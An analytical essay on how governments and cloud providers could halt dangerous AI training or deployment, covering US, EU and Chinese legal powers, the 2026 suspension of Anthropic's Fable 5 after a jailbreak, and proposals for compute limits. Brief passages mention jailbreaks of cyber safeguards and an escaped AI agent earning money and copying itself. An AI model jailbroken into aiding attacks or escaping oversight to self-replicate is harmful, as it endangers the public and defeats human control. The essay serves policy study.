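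Export law also applies inside the US, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. But a lab whose American staff train a model on American machines exports nothing. A letter could keep the lab's foreign researchers away from the weights, which would slow some projects. Rozenshtein warns that such a letter could also exclude the people best able to fix the problem.

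The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has already used such powers to restrict certain cloud services to Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Such an order could quickly bar every American provider from serving a foreign developer. The Act is poorly suited to use against a domestic lab, even one with some foreign investors, because the threat would come from inside the US. The Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", and one company has argued in court that AI models and their answers qualify.

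The Defense Production Act fits domestic training better, because Congress wrote it during the Korean War to direct American industry. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. A president might use the allocation power to direct cloud providers' AI chips to other customers, leaving a dangerous project with none.

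Nobody has tested this use of the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He adds that courts distrust sweeping claims based on vague laws, which is partly why the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

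The same law lets the government demand information. President Biden used it to make developers report on their training and safety tests, in an order that President Trump later revoked. Similar reports could help officials decide which project to stop.

| Power | Whom it reaches | How fast | Covers a US lab training at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Companies that export controlled technology or share it with foreign nationals | Hours | No, except for the lab's foreign staff |
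| Emergency economic powers | Companies whose dealings involve a foreign interest | As soon as the president signs an order | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act | American industry, for national defense | Days | Perhaps, through the allocation power |

### Europe and China

The European Commission has clearer powers over general-purpose models, but they apply later in a model's life. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. The Commission can evaluate such a model, require its developer to reduce the risk, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the Commission can also update the threshold without a full vote of the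 European Parliament.

However, the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it would struggle to use these powers to end a training run, even one in France. The powers also apply to the model's developer, not to the cloud provider that rents it chips.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. They cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt models that a company develops but doesn't release. But Beijing depends much less on such rules. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, and a Chinese cloud provider would probably not defy an order to drop a customer.

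### How the US government switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They used the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending their software.

Outside researchers had already been looking for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. On the day of the release, a researcher at the UK's AISI wrote that within hours his team had found one that worked on single questions (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). After two more days of testing, it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps.

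A warning from Amazon seems to have mattered more. Its researchers had got Fable to give them information that could help in a cyberattack, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) dates Jassy's first approach to Thursday, June 11. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

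Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. According to Politico, Amodei had argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

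Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, wherever they were, access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

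This order applied to one developer's models, not to cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped offering Fable to their customers because Anthropic had withdrawn it, but they could still rent chips to Anthropic. Anthropic kept the weights, and the reported terms did not stop its American staff from training another model.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government. On June 26, Commerce let a set of American organizations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and both models were available again on July 1.

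Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

The government acted about a day after Amazon's warning, whereas Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with compute and owns part of it, took its concerns to officials instead of closing Anthropic's account. Other providers may do the same, since giving a warning harms them less than breaking a contract. But Amazon found the problem by using a released model, so the case is weak evidence that a provider would notice danger in a model still in training.

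### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

By June, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in conflict for months because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for military contractors. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), the designation was still in force in mid-June while Anthropic challenged it in court.

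The designation does not seem to have reduced Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon expanded its supply agreement with Anthropic in April, and SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May, though both companies also work for the Pentagon. The military did stop using many of Anthropic's models. By June, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere, as Roytburg reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026).

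A broader measure could have cut off Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX are all Pentagon contractors, and are also the companies most likely to be able to host a run on 500,000 chips. If the Pentagon made them choose between their military contracts and a particular AI lab, it could cut that lab off from almost the whole market for frontier compute without an order to every provider. Courts might well reject such a measure, since Rozenshtein considers even the narrower designation actually made legally dubious.

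### Plans for halting training

The June order stopped people from using a finished model. Researchers and politicians have proposed ways to stop training before a dangerous model exists.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls its plan a "Compute Pause Button". It gives two examples of limits that could trigger closer scrutiny: 10^25 operations for a training run, or a speed of 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. These limits are very different in practice. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training limit in about three days:

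10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 250,000 seconds

Regulators would therefore have to know what the cluster was doing, as well as how big it was. The plan includes a worldwide register of chips, checks on customers, and audits of data centers. It would also build some enforcement into the chips. With *offline licensing*, a chip could perform only a certain number of operations before its owner needed a new license. If a license covered a week's work, a regulator could stop a training run within a week by refusing to renew the license, even if the developer owned the chips and kept them off the internet.

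According to the paper, a software version could be ready within a year, but a well-funded developer might tamper with it or forge licenses. Tamper-resistant hardware would take longer and would not cover chips already in use unless owners fitted them with new parts. Inspectors would also have to watch for runs split into smaller ones.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, rates how ready such measures are. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centers and protect whistleblowers without new technology. Reliable location tracking and controls inside the chips don't have working prototypes yet. A government that had to act this year would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and paperwork.

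One of the paper's plans assumes that leaders act only after serious harm. They would first shut down the dangerous systems, then monitor data centers or switch off their chips. Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival countries could easily verify this because the factories are large and few. Stopping production would slow the growth of compute but leave existing chips running. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, that is still enough for 100 training runs of 500,000 chips each.

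*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter plan. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval for those above 10^22. Training Grok 4 took 500 times the upper limit. Even the academic Marin run would be illegal, and Covenant-72B would need approval.

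Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until someone developed reliable monitoring devices. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The limit does much less to stop someone from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s can run one copy of a 1-terabyte model, so a small group could run a stolen model of that size without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

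The proposed agreement would also restrict research on better training methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained within the upper limit in about four years. The coalition would monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. It would respond to countries that broke the rules with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt their projects by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

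In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act, which is not yet law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a way to review models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

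That definition is closer to the danger than a count of operations is, but it is harder to enforce because providers cannot tell whether an unfinished model will match human abilities. The regulator would probably still need a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, as Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

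| Proposal | What it would stop | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a limit, such as 10^25 operations | Chip register, customer checks and audits | Licenses built into chips, fines and seizures |
| *Technical Requirements* | Training, use or modification of dangerous models, depending on the plan | Chip tracking and inspections | Closing data centers or chip factories |
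| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, or above 10^22 without approval | Inspectors wherever there are more than 16 H100-equivalents | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development for a time | Reviews by a new federal regulator | Prison and the "corporate death penalty" |

### When the government is wrong

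The evidence behind the June order now looks weak. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the attack code that Amazon had obtained from Fable. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling such abilities normal in any model that writes secure code. The government acted without an interagency review. The head of BIS told Congress that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

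Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that the cautious choice is to stop access immediately and settle the technical dispute later. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model. A British member of parliament said that hospitals had been using it, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

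A mistaken order against a training run would harm far fewer people, because nobody relies on an unfinished model. If the order left 500,000 chips idle for 18 days, it would waste about $430 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. A frontier lab could survive that loss and resume training from its checkpoint. Officials can therefore justify a short halt to training on weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a popular service.

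### Orders as a political weapon

The Pentagon dispute made it hard to tell whether the government was acting against a danger or against a company it disliked. Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it proved the Pentagon was right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute. Nolan reported that an administration official said other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same risk.

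The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the Trump administration, argued that official requests are voluntary "in name only" if companies can expect punishment for refusing. Favoritism could also protect a dangerous project, since a president might never issue an order against an ally's company.

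Days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against political favoritism. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their proposed agreement, which involves tracking researchers as well as chips. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom much more. That argument will persuade only readers who already think someone may soon build superintelligence.

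### What courts could do

An order can work for weeks even if a court would eventually overturn it. Companies that ignore an export control or a Defense Production Act order risk criminal penalties, so a commercial lab would probably comply first and sue afterward. But Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes suspend a Defense Production Act order within days.

The June order had several legal weaknesses. Commerce had traditionally held that using software over the internet was not an export, and the regulation it cited concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, not all foreigners. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the required process for controlling a new technology. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which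 left the court little time to rule on it.

The government may therefore be able to impose a short emergency halt even if its legal authority is doubtful, but a halt of several months would give the developer time to win in court. To stop a project permanently, the government would need a clearer law from Congress.

### Moving the project abroad

A developer under an order at home might try to finish its model in another country. American-run data centers abroad would also have to refuse it, and few foreign companies could host a frontier training run. Export law is more useful against this move than against domestic training. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case of technology that the Commerce Department can control, so the department could forbid the developer to send its partly trained weights abroad while another order stopped the training at home.

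Enforcing that ban would be difficult. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. A lab could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint abroad in minutes, and officials might never know. But the lab would then need a very large cluster, which is physical and much easier to find. A related bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would limit access to such hardware by halting construction of large data centers and banning exports of AI chips and networking equipment to countries without comparable rules, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*.

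Repeated orders could lead other countries to depend less on American companies. After Fable disappeared, French and British politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. If they build it, a developer refused by American companies will have more providers to turn to.

Foreign competitors could also catch up without hosting the refused project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American frontier in about six months.

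## What a delay is worth

A cutoff that merely delays a project is worthwhile only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the danger and the cutoff doesn't make the finished project more dangerous.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if its developer finishes it on schedule. A year of preparation would lower that to 6%, but the cutoff pushes the developer to a secretive host and weaker safeguards, which adds 3 points. The chance is then 9%, so the delay has helped a little. If nobody prepares, the chance is 13%, and the cutoff has made things worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. (A disaster next year is also better than the same disaster this year, but that is a small gain if the harm is permanent.)

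### How long a developer has to wait

A developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips can spend two and a half years on a 90-day run, or it can wait for better training methods. If these reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires by a factor of r each year, a tenth of the compute will be enough after:

wait in years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

The developer then still has to do the 90-day run. It could finish sooner by starting before the methods are good enough for a 90-day run and accepting a longer one. If the methods improve threefold each year, for example, the quickest plan is to wait 11 months and then train for 11 months.

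| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until a tenth is enough | Quickest plan | Delay compared with the original 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | Wait 11 months, train for 11 | 19 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | Wait 9 months, train for 5 | 11 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | Wait 7 months, train for 3 | 7 months |

Cheaper chips shorten the wait for a developer that can still buy them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At the slowest rate in the table, that would cut the wait for a developer with a fixed budget from 2.1 years to 1.5.

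### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The lowest rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They counted only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, have since become much more important.

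The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, Scher looked for models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that record fell. The weighted average across the scores was a 60-fold fall per year, but the median was 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

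Ho has since raised his own estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says his answer might change from day to day. Across that range, a developer left with a tenth of its compute would wait between 7 months and 3.3 years to reach what it could have reached with all of it.

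Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catching up, which is easier than doing something first. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can train its model on the output of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*. Ho cites an early example, a small model called DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. A lab at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the faster rates apply mainly to developers that are behind.

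The data are also thin. At one score, Scher's method implied that the compute requirement was falling 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on his post objected to how widely the results varied and pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Still, their forecasts for the following year were similar: the commenter predicted about 13-fold and Scher 20-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used nearly the same method to check its main results and got a median of 10-fold, with individual estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

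Another difficulty is that some improvements help only developers with a lot of compute. Earlier work had found that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Most of the gains they could explain came from two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

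At a hundredfold gain over 11 years, a tenfold saving takes five and a half years. That rate could apply to a group with a handful of chips, but probably not to a lab reduced from 160,000 chips to 16,000, which would still be training at a very large scale. The evidence is also shaky, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to much larger ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities stop improving once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to huge clusters because they had huge clusters. A lab with only a small cluster would look for different methods.

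Estimates still disagreed in late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Tadepalli finds that estimates differ by a factor of ten and combines four of them into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, which implies a wait of two and a half years. Because he is interested in automated research, he gives half the weight to how fast running a model gets cheaper, which makes his figure a poor guide to training.

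Progress in algorithms may also be getting faster. METR (2026) reported in July many credible claims that AI had begun to speed it up, but said it was hard to tell by how much. If the yearly improvement rose from 10-fold to 100-fold, the wait for a 10-fold improvement would fall from a year to six months.

### How dangerous abilities spread

Cheaper training has two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance. In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The *performance effect* lets everyone, including the companies that spend the most, get a better model for the same money. Dangerous abilities therefore spread from the leading labs to companies with moderate budgets, and eventually to individuals.

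Other people can prepare in the time between those stages. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. People can see what the best models already do, so they know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI. Toner thinks that trying to keep a given ability from criminals forever would fail and would require very intrusive surveillance. But she supports delaying its spread for a limited time, along with better forecasts of which abilities are coming, since an earlier warning also lengthens the buffer.

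A developer denied cloud access may have to wait longer than the average rate of progress suggests, because it has to learn about new methods before it can use them. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading labs publish much less than they used to, so their advances spread mainly through leaks, departing employees and independent discovery. A small group with no contacts at those labs could be well behind.

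### What people could do with the time

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She calls these ideas a non-expert's sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly for reducing the harm that a widely available AI ability can do, since restricting access gets harder as more developers appear.

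Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long some useful tasks take:

| Task | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI looks for ways its agents could escape and fixes them | 6 days | Training resumed |
| Anthropic trains a filter against the method Amazon found | At most 18 days | The filter blocked the method more than 99% of the time |
| Congress considers export controls on rented compute | More than 10 months since the House vote | Not yet law |
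| The US government tries to make cloud providers verify foreign customers | 29 months from the proposal to June 2026 | No binding rule |

Engineers can fix a known fault in days or weeks, whereas new laws and rules can take years. A short delay is therefore most useful to people who already know what they want to fix, or to a government that drafted its emergency powers in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic were fixing their own systems, but a developer that has just moved its project abroad to avoid oversight is unlikely to install a filter. The fixes then have to be made elsewhere, for example at the hospitals and power companies that its model might attack.

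Software companies can use a delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos for this reason, but that does not show how many attacks the head start prevented. Pilz and colleagues expect leading labs' models to help with such defense, but they warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

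Talks between governments would probably take more than a month. Barnett wants the US and China to begin sharing the locations of their large data centers and information about what their models can do, so that they have some trust to build on in a crisis. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, it would have about six months to reach an agreement.

A delay is harder to use well when the danger is the AI system itself. Toner excludes this case from her argument, because societies have often adapted to criminals with new tools but have never had to control machines more capable than people. Researchers could use the delay to work on safety, but nobody knows how much time they would need. If an AI agent has already escaped, it can also use the delay to earn money and copy itself.

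### What happened to nuclear programs

Governments have tried for decades to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by imposing sanctions and refusing to sell equipment. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s, sanctions had failed to halt programs that were already under way. He still considers them successful because the threat of sanctions deterred the countries with the most to lose from starting programs, so the countries that did face sanctions were unusually determined. Cloud cutoffs might similarly deter cautious companies but fail to stop a developer that has already decided to continue.

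R. Scott Kemp argued that governments relied too heavily on restricting sales of nuclear technology, and that it was a mistake to assume most countries could not build nuclear weapons without imports, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (2018), Ariel Petrovics analyzed more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2012. She concluded that the most common forms of pressure were more likely to encourage a weapons program than to reverse one, and that what mattered most was how the pressure affected the country's sense of security. A state-backed AI developer might likewise treat a cutoff as proof that it needs its own chips.

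A delay could still help to end a nuclear program. Governments speed up, slow down or abandon work on a bomb as costs and threats change, so a slower program gives them more chances to change their minds. The directors of an AI company might also reconsider during a long delay, especially if investors were losing patience.

The comparison with nuclear controls fails in an important way because AI models get easier to make over time. Toner says that an ability that once required a world-class cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world where a bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way, so nuclear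 controls can keep working for decades, while compute controls have to cover smaller and smaller users to achieve the same thing.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can also be copied. Each bomb needs its own nuclear material, but one successful training run is enough for everyone who gets a copy of the weights. A training run can finish in 90 days, which leaves much less time for inspections and diplomacy than a weapons program that lasts for years.

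### What repeated cutoffs would do

A project that leaves the cloud may become invisible to the defenders who are supposed to use the delay. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that cloud monitoring cannot detect chemical or biological weapons work by people who run capable models on their own hardware. Defenders would then know that the project was late, but not when it was likely to finish.

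Each cutoff also gives other customers a reason to buy their own chips or rent from a foreign company. This works against Barnett's advice to keep chips in a few large data centers, and he considers the spread of chips among many owners practically irreversible. A government that cuts off one project could therefore find it harder to stop a more dangerous one later.

The change would take some time at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt data center, so a renting lab that started building after the first cutoff would remain exposed for roughly two years. Suppose the first cutoff gains six months, and each later one gains half as much as the one before:

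6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

If each cutoff provided half as much delay as the one before, the first would use up half of all the delay that cutoffs could ever provide. The halving is a made-up figure, but if cutoffs do become less effective with use, a government should be reluctant to use the first one on weak evidence.

Cutting off a lab would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The delayed model might have helped researchers find a drug or programmers fix a flaw, and the lab's other customers could lose a service they depend on. These losses are largest when the project belongs to a leading lab.

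### A one-month delay to a leading lab

If a provider takes 500,000 chips away from the leading lab for 30 days, the lab loses about $720 million of computing, at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. Such a lab could afford that loss.

Its lead over its rivals may be more fragile. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A gap of two points is about seven weeks of progress, so losing a month would have cost OpenAI more than half of its lead. (This compares only released models, and two points may be within the index's margin of error.)

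If the danger comes from an ability that every leading lab will soon have, delaying the leading project gains no more time than its lead over the next lab. If that lead is seven weeks, a one-month delay postpones the ability by a month, but a six-month delay postpones it by only seven weeks, because a rival gets there first. If that rival is less careful, the longer delay may leave everyone worse off. A government could gain more time only by stopping the rivals too.

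A month is more valuable if the danger is specific to one lab's model. Engineers could test the model, find the fault and train a filter in that time, as Anthropic did in June. But this requires the lab's cooperation, and a cooperative lab might have paused without losing its chips. If the lab refuses, it will probably spend the month looking for another provider.

### A one-year delay to a developer far behind

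A one-year delay to a developer that is two years behind the frontier looks much more useful. Defenders would have three years to prepare instead of two, and they could study the dangerous ability in the leading labs' models throughout. No other company would gain an important lead, and few people would miss the delayed model.

To gain that year, a government would have to cut the developer's compute to about a third if methods improve threefold a year, a tenth if they improve tenfold, or a sixtieth at the fastest rate. These fractions apply if the developer waits for better methods instead of starting early. Such cuts may be possible if the developer needs thousands of rented chips.

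More importantly, the developer may not need to finish its own model. If open models still trail the best closed ones by less than a year, a developer two years behind the best closed models could download a model with the ability it wanted long before it could train one. Delaying its training run by a year would then gain almost nothing. The delay would matter only if companies also stopped publishing such models, or if the developer wanted something that no published model could do.

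A specialized model for designing viruses or toxins might be an example. But if it were as small as AlphaFold 2, 100 H100s could train it in about a month:

10^23 ÷ (100 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

With only ten chips, the same run would take almost ten months, so losing the other 90 would delay it by nearly nine months. However, a group that needs only 100 chips can try one small provider after another, or buy the chips itself.
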